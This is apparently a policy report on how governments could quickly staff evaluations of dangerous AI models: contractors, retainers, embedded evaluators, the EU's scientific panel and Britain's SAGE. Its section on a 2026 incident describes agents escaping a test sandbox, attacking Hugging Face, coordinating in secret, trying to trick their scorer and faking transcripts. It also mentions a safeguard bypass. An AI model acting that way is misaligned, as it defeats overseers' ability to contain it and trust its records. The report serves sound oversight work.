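| Divestment | Days for public shares, often months for private ones | None, if she agrees | Her employer's interests, if she still works there |
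| Recusal | Immediate | All of hers, for that model | None from her, but somebody has to replace her |
| Waiver | Days | None | The whole conflict |
| Information barriers | Hours, if prepared | Some, because she sees less | Her shares and her employer |
| Mixed team from rival companies | A day or two, with people on call | Little | Interests that the companies share |
| Company staff run the tests, officials judge | Hours | Little, if the officials are capable | Staff may not try their hardest |

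Divestment is poorly suited to a surge. Few engineers would give up $2 million in unvested shares for ten days' work at CAISI. A company could legally let an engineer's shares vest early if she joined the government temporarily as a special government employee, but to sell private shares she would still need a buyer and often the company's permission. Special government employees also cannot postpone capital gains tax when they sell assets to comply with ethics rules, although permanent officials can.

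The number of evaluators an agency loses to recusal depends on how strictly it applies the rule. Suppose CAISI has 12 engineers on call, three from each of four leading companies, and one of those companies produces the alarming model. Nine engineers remain if only that company's staff must withdraw, but none remain if competitors' staff must withdraw too. Most agencies would want to keep some of the nine, so they would need waivers.

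An official could sign a waiver quickly if lawyers had drafted it in advance, but would struggle to justify calling a $2 million holding too small to matter. A waiver also protects the engineer from prosecution without making her findings more credible. It makes most sense for someone with a small financial stake and a rare skill, such as a virologist who owns a few thousand dollars of shares in one developer.

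Information barriers can keep what an engineer learns from reaching her employer, and they can also keep her from learning things that would bias her work. For example, CAISI could give her three models under code names and ask her to test them all equally hard. Experienced evaluators might recognise a model by its style within minutes, so code names would work better for people who only score the outputs.

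On a mixed team, an engineer from the company that built the model would work beside one from a competitor. If both report that the model can write a working attack, the finding is hard to dismiss as commercially motivated. If they disagree, officials know which test to repeat first. But opposite biases do not reliably cancel out, and the engineers also share some interests. For example, both companies might suffer if the team concluded that every leading model was too dangerous to release.

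Having company staff run the tests while officials judge the results is probably the best arrangement for the first two or three days. The staff would still be working for the company and not for the government, so section 208 would not apply to them and the agency would not have to appoint anyone. It could work like this:

1. Officials choose the tests, and the developer freezes one version of the model.
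2. The developer's staff run an older model first and reproduce a score that officials already know, which shows that the equipment and settings work.
3. They test the new model while officials watch and keep complete records.
4. Officials repeat a sample of the tests without the company's help.
5. The company signs a list of every elicitation technique it has tried. Knowingly lying to the federal government about this would be a crime.

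The main weakness of this arrangement is that the developer's staff could leave out the technique most likely to reveal a danger. To reduce this risk, officials could ask engineers from rival companies what they would try on such a model, then have the developer's staff try it without showing the rivals the results. The arrangement also needs officials who can tell a thorough attempt from a half-hearted one, so it would be of little use to a government without a standing team.

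### Trade secrets and competition law

In a week of testing, an evaluator from a rival company may learn how a model reasons, where it is weak and when its developer plans to release it. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees, including temporary ones, to disclose trade secrets they learn at work. But it is much harder to prove that an evaluator used what she remembered than that she disclosed it. Back at her own company, she might drop an approach she had seen fail at the other developer, without telling anyone why.

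CAISI could limit what an evaluator lent by a competitor learns about a developer's model by giving her access to it on a government computer and withholding the details of its training. Her employer could agree to keep her off competing projects for a few months afterwards, but this would make it less willing to lend her. The developer could also be allowed to object to particular evaluators, provided it did so within hours and could not reject everyone. Without these limits, a company could delay an unwelcome assessment by disputing who should conduct it.

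Competition law is mainly a problem for teams that mix staff from rival companies. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict trade, and regulators become suspicious when rivals exchange plans about prices or product launches. Testing a model under the government's direction is quite different, but engineers could stray into side conversations about, for instance, whether both companies should delay their next release. A government lawyer should give the team a short list of forbidden subjects, and an official should attend its meetings.

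The companies' lawyers may still refuse to release staff until they have something in writing. The Defense Production Act allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but the agreement took months to prepare. That spring, the antitrust agencies promised to answer companies' questions about joint work on the pandemic within seven days. Even seven days would use up most of the time available after a capability jump, so CAISI would need to put its questions to the agencies before a jump happens.

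## Independent evaluators on retainer: lessons from the Hugging Face investigation of 2026

Evaluators at nonprofits and research firms don't build competing models, so a government can use them without most of the precautions that engineers from rival companies require. It could sign a retainer with their employer, though no government seems to have used one in an AI emergency. The closest example is an investigation that OpenAI arranged in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

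### How METR and Redwood Research investigated the intrusion

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability when they escaped their isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July. On 29 July the company reached an agreement with METR, and three evaluators started work at its offices that evening. The same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour and that their work would inform its report.

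OpenAI invited the evaluators, set the dates the investigation covered, and decided which records to hand over. The evaluators were not acting for any government. They could start quickly partly because METR already knew the company. OpenAI was one of four developers in the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR had also published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resemble questions in that proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

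The evaluators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked as a contractor for METR. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Records | What the evaluators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work at first, about 285 by the end | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285, which covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity | The main kinds of activity, but not how sophisticated the agents' coordination was |
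| 15–16 August | About 1,300, covering over 90 percent | A fairly complete sequence of events |

They also received messages the agents had left for one another, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR and Redwood published a joint report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack, and roughly 95 percent of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted route. Most seemed to be looking for information about the program that would score them, in order to trick it. The evaluators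 found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, three people's time for six days would cost about $29,000, so the computing was worth roughly 14 times as much as the labour on site. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The evaluators caught them making several mistakes and could not rule out that they had also been deceptive.

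OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The evaluators could tell readers if a redaction mattered, and they said that none did except where noted.

The terms left some questions open. The evaluators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. The agreement also excluded the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious traffic to agents in an earlier run of the test and let that run continue, but the evaluators had no mandate to judge that decision.

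### What would have differed if a government had called

If CAISI had had a retainer with METR and an access agreement with OpenAI, the evaluators could have started on about 21 July instead of 29 July. Without the access agreement, they might have started later than 29 July. An air crash investigator can demand records by law, but CAISI would have had to ask OpenAI for them.

A government would also have wanted to know whether the agents had broken into anything else, whether OpenAI had really contained them, and whether the research model was a capability jump. The agreement excluded the first two questions, and answering the third properly would have required running the model. METR and Redwood carried out a good investigation, but a government would also have needed an assessment of the model's abilities.

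With a government client, the evaluators would have had less reason to worry about offending OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A government might have put its own pressure on them, though, since the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments only the month before.

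Company staff might have talked more freely to people working for the government if the law had protected them. Thezvi reports that OpenAI later fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious.

The first report would probably have been no better. After two days on site, the evaluators had seen less than a third of the relevant activity, and they learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked parts of their transcripts. An official who acted on the first draft would not have known that some of the evidence was unreliable. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*,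 though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A retainer should therefore pay for return visits as well as a quick start.

### Ways for a government to buy evaluators' time

The usual American form of retainer is an indefinite-quantity contract. The agency and the contractor agree in advance on prices, types of work, and a minimum and maximum amount. When the agency needs work done, it issues a task order, a short document that describes the job under the agreed terms. The contractor has to accept orders within the limits, and the agency has to buy at least the minimum. If several organisations hold such contracts, the agency normally lets them compete for each order, but it can skip the competition when the need is urgent.

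An agency without a contract can use an exception for unusual and compelling urgency, which lets officials sign one without full competition and write the justification afterwards. They still have to approach as many suppliers as practicable, and the contract can normally last no more than a year. They also cannot use the exception to make up for a lack of advance planning, which might be a problem for an agency that has had years of warnings about capability jumps. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 has a similar exception, but only for urgency that the department did not cause and could not have foreseen.

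Small purchases are easier because, since October 2025, US agencies have generally been able to use simplified procedures for purchases of up to $350,000. Six evaluators for 20 days, at about $1,600 a day each, would cost about $192,000. But also buying as much computing as METR used at OpenAI would bring the total well over the limit.

Research agreements are looser. CAISI has one with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets outsiders examine data or models that the owner keeps private. Under the common federal form, a government laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, and the partner has no duty to respond in an emergency. CAISI's predecessor had a similarly loose arrangement with Scale AI. Developers could test their models with the company and choose whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First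 Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Such agreements are useful for building tests and getting to know people.

The times below are estimates. They assume that the evaluators already have access to the model and any clearances they need.

| Arrangement | Before signature | From the call to the first day of work |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite-quantity contract | Six months to a year | One to five days |
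| Urgent contract | Several days to two weeks, during the emergency | A day or two after signature |
| Small purchase | One to four weeks, during the emergency | A day or two after signature |
| Research agreement | One to six months | Whenever the partner agrees |

A contract signed beforehand is also safer from legal challenge. A losing bidder can protest a new contract to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency has to stop work in the meantime or justify continuing. Bidders generally cannot protest a civilian agency's task order of $10 million or less under an existing contract.

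### Draft terms for a retainer

An ordinary consulting contract would leave out most of what matters in the first week. A useful retainer might include these terms:

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Response | A lead evaluator joins a call within 4 hours. Three people start work within 24 hours and six within 72, including at weekends. |
| People | The contractor names 12 people, including at least three who can lead elicitation, and updates the list every three months. The agency sponsors clearances for six. |
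| Model access | The team receives a frozen version without safeguards within 24 hours, and each later version that the developer says is safer. |
| Liability | The government pays for damage caused by tests that it approved. The contractor pays if its staff ignored the agreed precautions. |
| Publication | The contractor may publish after 60 days. Officials can remove classified material and trade secrets but not unwelcome findings. |
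| Priority | The agency has first claim on the named people for 30 days. The contractor discloses every similar promise to anyone else. |

METR could not promise a government access to OpenAI's models, because only OpenAI can grant it. A government therefore needs a separate access agreement with each developer. The agreement should cover new versions, because developers often fix a weakness just before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards and that, although OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, the institute could not properly test the final version.

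Clearances take longer for contractors than the draft term suggests. A firm generally needs its own facility clearance before its employees can hold personal clearances through it, and an agency has to sponsor the firm. A small nonprofit may never have needed a facility clearance.

The liability term became more important in 2026. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. If a model attacked a hospital's computers during a test, a claim for damages could bankrupt an organisation the size of METR. US agencies generally cannot promise to cover unlimited losses, because Congress has not set aside the money. A 1958 law lets some departments cover defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks, but lawyers would need to decide well before an emergency whether it applied.

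The promise of priority is the hardest to enforce. A court could award the government money if a contractor sent nobody, but that would not help during the week of the emergency. The best protection is probably regular paid work. The guaranteed minimum could be a yearly exercise, which would cost $96,000 for 12 people working five days at $1,600 a day. The exercise would also show which of the 12 come when called.

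### What contractors may decide

American law allows only government officials to perform functions very closely tied to the public interest. Contractors can collect and analyse evidence and recommend action, but they cannot set policy or make binding decisions for the government. For example, METR could report that a model completed an attack in six of ten attempts and advise officials to restrict the model. An official would have to decide whether that success rate was dangerous enough, and whether to issue the order.

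If the official cannot follow the tests, the contractor effectively makes the decision. Agencies are therefore supposed to supervise contractors more closely when their work comes close to a reserved function. CAISI would need at least one employee who could question the elicitation lead and ask for a test to be repeated.

Officials also cannot normally direct a contractor's staff day to day as if they were employees. They give instructions to the contractor's manager, within the task order. An assessment may change direction several times in a week, so the order should state the question and leave the choice of tests open. Otherwise the team may have to wait for an amendment each time a result surprises them.

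### Research centres and university laboratories

Mingyan Liu wanted a federally funded research centre to check the NSA's verdicts. An agency that sponsors such a centre can give it new work without another competition. NIST sponsors a cybersecurity centre run by MITRE, so CAISI could probably place an order there within one to three weeks, or within days if the two had prepared the order in advance. Other agencies need the sponsor's approval, which adds time. The Energy Department's laboratories work under similar arrangements and have specialists who can judge questions about nuclear weapons.

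Research centres are less likely than independent evaluators to have people who spend every week eliciting capabilities from the newest models. CAISI could order evaluations from a research centre that had independent evaluators as subcontractors. The centre would supply the contract and cleared staff, and a METR or Apollo researcher would lead the elicitation on unclassified work.

Universities are more varied, and a few run large defence laboratories, such as Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which do classified work and can take orders much as the research centres do. An ordinary campus laboratory usually insists on the freedom to publish, employs many foreign students, and may receive grants or computing credits from the developer. It would be most useful for judging results in its own field, such as whether a model's plan for growing a virus would work.

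### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR has plenty of other funding and could survive without the tokens, but it could not do most of its work without access, and a company that disliked a report could stop cooperating.

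Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement better than the operational one. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has more trouble with the financial requirement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

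Federal purchasing rules already cover this problem as an organisational conflict of interest. An agency is supposed to check whether a contractor's other work might make its advice less objective, and then avoid or reduce the conflict. For AI evaluators, officials should ask what the organisation would lose if it reported something the developer disliked. A government can reduce that loss by paying for the work, supplying the computing, and securing access through its own agreement with the developer. The evaluators would then depend more on the government, which is one reason to let them publish their findings.

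### Embedded evaluators as a source of emergency staff

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could be very useful in an emergency because they would already have accounts, laptops and some knowledge of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

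By December the two companies had gone different distances towards the pledge.

| Team | Company | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Risk assessment, announced 15 October | No customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards, at an early stage | Anthropic pays |
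| Apollo, six people | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, for four months | Restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during one large training run | Narrow scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own tests of model behaviour, for six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

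METR's arrangement with Anthropic has the strongest terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

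OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on requests for more access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the teams could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

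A government could not simply call in these evaluators during a capability jump. Their agreements set narrow tasks, and most of OpenAI's agreements cover how models behave, not how well they can hack or help with a biological weapon. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a promise not to publish might also make its staff hesitate to brief a minister. METR's team at Anthropic could probably help most, but it would be little help if the alarming model belonged to Google.

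Governments could ask AI companies to add a clause to each agreement with embedded evaluators, allowing the evaluators to brief a named official about a dangerous capability within hours, after telling the company but without needing its permission. The clause would also commit the company to widening the evaluators' access if the government asked for an urgent assessment. The developers who signed the White House accord in September have promised only to work with an external auditor or evaluator, so they would have to accept such a clause voluntarily. The best time to ask is probably before the broader second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, because they have not yet settled its details.

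## Academic panels on call: the EU's scientific panel and Britain's SAGE

Embedded evaluators know one company's models well but work on that company's terms. Academics are usually more independent, and governments have long consulted them in emergencies. The EU has a standing panel of 60 experts, most of them academics, to help enforce its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across its member states. Britain instead assembles a new Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for each emergency.

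### Who sits on the EU panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, through its AI Office. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Each of 30 European countries should have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable people apply, and people from elsewhere can fill at most a fifth of the seats. Nationality can therefore decide up to half of the places, which is normal for an EU body but an odd way to choose a testing team.

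Recruiting the EU's scientific panel took almost a year. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The European Commission's page about the panel lists expertise in testing models' capabilities, hacking and measuring computing power, among other subjects. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair. A few members test advanced models for a living. Hjalmar Wijk of METR helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research. Charlotte Stix was also at Apollo when she co-wrote a report on preparing for a loss of control over AI systems (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The Commission would probably want these members most in an emergency, but METR's and Apollo's other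 clients would want them too.

Panel members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might compromise them, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who drafts a warning on her own initiative apparently receives nothing beyond expenses.

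### What the panel has done so far

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. There is no public record of it issuing one by early December 2026. The Commission mentions none on its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, or in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November. The rules do not clearly require the Commission to publish alerts, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

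On 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. The panel was only four months old, and the Commission had been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August, so the delay is a poor guide to how fast the panel would act now.

After that meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The panel thus influenced an investigation without, as far as outsiders know, using its formal power.

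### From a member's concern to an evaluation

The Act lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel can also send one if it thinks a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", a legal class for the most capable models. A model that shows a capability jump will usually be in that class already, so concrete risk is the more useful ground.

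Suppose a member who studies computer security finds that a newly released model can break into hospital networks. She drafts an alert that gives the company's contact point, the facts and her reasons. At least 31 of the 60 members must then support it. The panel's rules of procedure can allow voting by silence, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing, so the vote need not take long. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. If the evidence came from an earlier information request to the developer, only the member leading that task and her two contributors may see it, so the other 57 would have to vote on a summary.

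The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. Before acting, the office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Commission can then send the company an information request with a deadline. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. Alternatively, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The Commission decides what access it needs and how soon the company must provide it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the model's weights and everything the company's own employees can reach. American evaluators have no comparable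 legal right.

| Step | Legal time limit | If everything goes well | If it goes slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member drafts the alert | None | 1 day | 1 week |
| 31 members support it | None in the regulation | 1 day | 1 week |
| AI Office decides whether to act | Two weeks from a complete alert | 1 day | 3 weeks, with a request for more information |
| AI Office informs and consults the Board | None | Same day | 1 week |
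| Company gives access | Whatever the Commission sets | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| Evaluators get a first usable result | None | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| Total | | 7 days | 12 weeks |

The last two columns are estimates because nobody has tried the process yet. In the fast case, an information request could go out on the third or fourth day, and the Commission could demand an answer within days. An evaluation could finish within a week only if the evaluators and tests were ready and nobody involved hesitated. The two-week limit covers only the decision to look into the model, not the time needed to find out whether it is dangerous.

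The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert, so in an emergency a panel member should phone it first. The formal alert would matter most if officials were reluctant to act, because it would require them to decide within a fixed time whether to use their powers or close the case.

It is less clear how far these powers cover an unreleased model. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not apply during research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Even on his reading, the law might not cover a model that alarmed its developer but remained under control.

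The Commission can also order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But it first needs preliminary grounds to think the company broke the Act, and building an unexpectedly capable model does not in itself break it.

### The AI Office's own technical capacity

The AI Office employed about 125 people in October 2026, The New Indian Express reports. They also work on areas such as copyright and transparency, and the Commission does not seem to publish how many of them can test a model. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff for testing and related research alone. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the office had nowhere near enough staff for the risks.

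The EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export control orders, and an anonymous official admitted that this could happen again. For part of that time, the Commission had no legal power to demand access. It has that power now, but an American company might still have to choose whether to comply with a European access decision or an American export control.

The Commission has tried to hire some of the expertise it lacks. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that it had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported in August that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose name is also on the panel's list, had become Lead Scientific Adviser. He could pass information quickly between the panel and officials, though an adviser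 with both roles is less free to criticise the office.

For now the Commission relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter, three European organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about evaluation results and computing use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that evaluating the newest models takes great expertise and enough time (reported by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

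### How Britain assembles SAGE

The Cabinet Office normally activates SAGE to support COBR, the government's crisis committee. The government's chief scientific adviser chairs SAGE, together with the chief medical officer in a health emergency. The chair chooses participants to suit the problem and can change them between meetings. SAGE called on nuclear specialists after the Fukushima accident and epidemiologists during the coronavirus pandemic. It has no legal power to demand information from a company.

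SAGE has often met within about a week of an emergency. It considered the contamination in Salisbury on the fifth day after the poisoning, and it met within a few days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 2009 it first met on swine flu about a week after the first British cases. In 2010 it first met about a week after an Icelandic volcano closed British airspace, roughly when flights were resuming. Its first coronavirus meeting was on 22 January 2020, three weeks after China reported the outbreak but before Britain had confirmed a case. These dates show only how soon experts began discussing each emergency, which is easier than giving ministers a useful answer.

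Participants declare their interests to SAGE's secretariat, but during the pandemic the government did not publish most participants' names until May 2020, or a register of their interests until late that year. In September 2020 newspapers reported that SAGE's chair, Patrick Vallance, held shares worth about £600,000 in his former employer GSK, a drug company that was helping to develop a coronavirus vaccine. The government replied that he had no part in commercial decisions about vaccines.

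After a capability jump, the chair could ask UK AISI to present its results and invite perhaps ten outsiders to question them. That could happen within a day or two if the government already had the outsiders' names, clearances and declarations. SAGE is better designed for speed than the EU panel because one person picks the experts and nobody has to win 31 votes. But SAGE meets only when the government calls it, while the EU panel can issue a warning that officials did not ask for and may not want.

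### Judging evidence and producing it

A panel could do a lot with test results that others have produced. For example, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack. A statistician could work out in minutes that the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Even a model that failed all ten attempts could have a true success rate of about 26 percent. An official who read "failed every time" would probably not realise this, so it is worth having a statistician in the room.

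The statistician would need more test runs to narrow the range. If the model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 21 and 40 percent. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 10 billion tokens, as well as access to the model and engineers to keep the tests running. A seat on a panel provides none of these, though a contract with a university laboratory might supply some of the engineers.

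Challenging official conclusions is still valuable. Before the US government restricted Fable, for example, a few academics could have asked for the comparison with weaker models, though CAISI or Anthropic would have had to run it.

The EU's rules partly account for the difference. The Commission can appoint a panel member to evaluate a model without another selection procedure, but it must consider whether this would bias her current work for the panel, and reassign that work if so. This is sensible because someone who has spent a week trying to break a model's safeguards is a poor judge of whether she tried hard enough. SAGE was less strict during the pandemic. University groups estimated how the virus would spread, and some of their leaders then discussed those estimates at SAGE. These leaders could explain their assumptions on the spot, but SAGE was partly judging its own members' work.

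### Whether academics are free of conflicts

Academics often have links to AI companies. Computer science departments accept their grants and donated computing power, professors consult for them, and doctoral students frequently go on to work for them. The EU panel's rules treat these links quite differently from one another.

| Interest | Treatment under the panel's rules |
|---|---|
| Job or personal consulting contract with a provider | Forbidden during the term if it could affect her independence |
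| Company grant to her laboratory | She declares it, but it is unclear whether a contract signed by her university counts as hers |
| Donated computing or free model access | The same |
| Shares | She declares them, with no explicit ban |
| Past job at an AI company | Allowed |
| Future job at an AI company | No waiting period after the term, though she should probably declare any negotiations |

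Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, both used to work at OpenAI. Their experience is useful, and the rules require them to disclose any remaining financial interest.

The rules for people who carry out evaluations are stricter. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert shares staff or resources with such a company. METR and Apollo signed agreements with OpenAI in November, which the Commission would probably have to consider before appointing Wijk or Hobbhahn to test an OpenAI model. It could still appoint them, but the panel's most experienced testers would need the closest vetting. Companies can also object to an evaluator, which could cause delays.

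Panel members can declare financial interests more easily than shared opinions. According to the University of Cambridge, five members of the panel, including the chair, work or have worked at the same Cambridge research centre. Nobody has suggested that this is improper, and the field is small. But after years of discussing AI risk with each other, the five may not give independent opinions about it.

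Academics therefore have conflicts of interest too, though they usually have less at stake than company engineers. A professor whose laboratory loses its free computing still keeps her salary. The panel has 60 members and a typical task needs three, so the Commission should usually be able to find people with no link to the company involved. The search would be quick if officials had already sorted members' declarations of interest by company.

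### Whether academics are current enough

A more worrying objection is that most academics see the newest models only after release, with safeguards on, and have little computing power for testing them. Their sense of what a model can do may come from the previous generation. If an emergency involves an unreleased model, they may never have used anything like it.

How much this matters depends on the question. A virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory plan would work without knowing which model wrote it, and the same statistics apply to ten attempts by any model. But academics who have not worked with recent models may not know which elicitation techniques the testers should have tried, or recognise how these models cheat. For instance, a panel that read the first draft on the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have accepted the agents' faked transcripts as genuine.

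The Commission could keep more of the panel's members current by appointing a few of them to help evaluate each major model, with the access its 2026 rules allow. University teaching would limit how often they could come, as it does for professors on US faculty appointments. Even so, if three different members took part each month, 36 of the 60 would get a turn each year. The AI Office would also learn which members could run a test themselves, which it can't tell from their publications.

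## Tests, computing power and model access arranged in advance

As soon as an emergency begins, evaluators need a model to test, computers to run it on, and tests worth running. CAISI gets models in two ways. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, so outsiders can access them only with the company's consent. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run these open-weight models without permission.

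### Closed models and the agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies had since renegotiated to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a task force of national security experts from across the government gives regular feedback. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,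 including some of unreleased models.

The provision for other agencies would be especially useful in a surge, because a biologist from the Energy Department could join a test without a new negotiation. A temporary appointee would presumably also count as a government evaluator, but a contractor's employee might not, so CAISI should settle contractors' status with each company beforehand.

All of this is voluntary. The announcement gives no deadline for handing over a model and mentions no penalty for refusing.

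The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error message by 11 May, and later to CAISI's site. Officials did not immediately explain why. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the removal.

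Deleting the web page did not in itself cancel any agreement, and some of the cooperation evidently continued. A July report from CAISI gave results for OpenAI and Anthropic models with safeguards disabled, which members of the public cannot do themselves. The report's main table includes no models from Google, Microsoft or xAI, so it doesn't show whether cooperation continued under the three newer agreements. According to the center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers, but it leads only unclassified evaluations.

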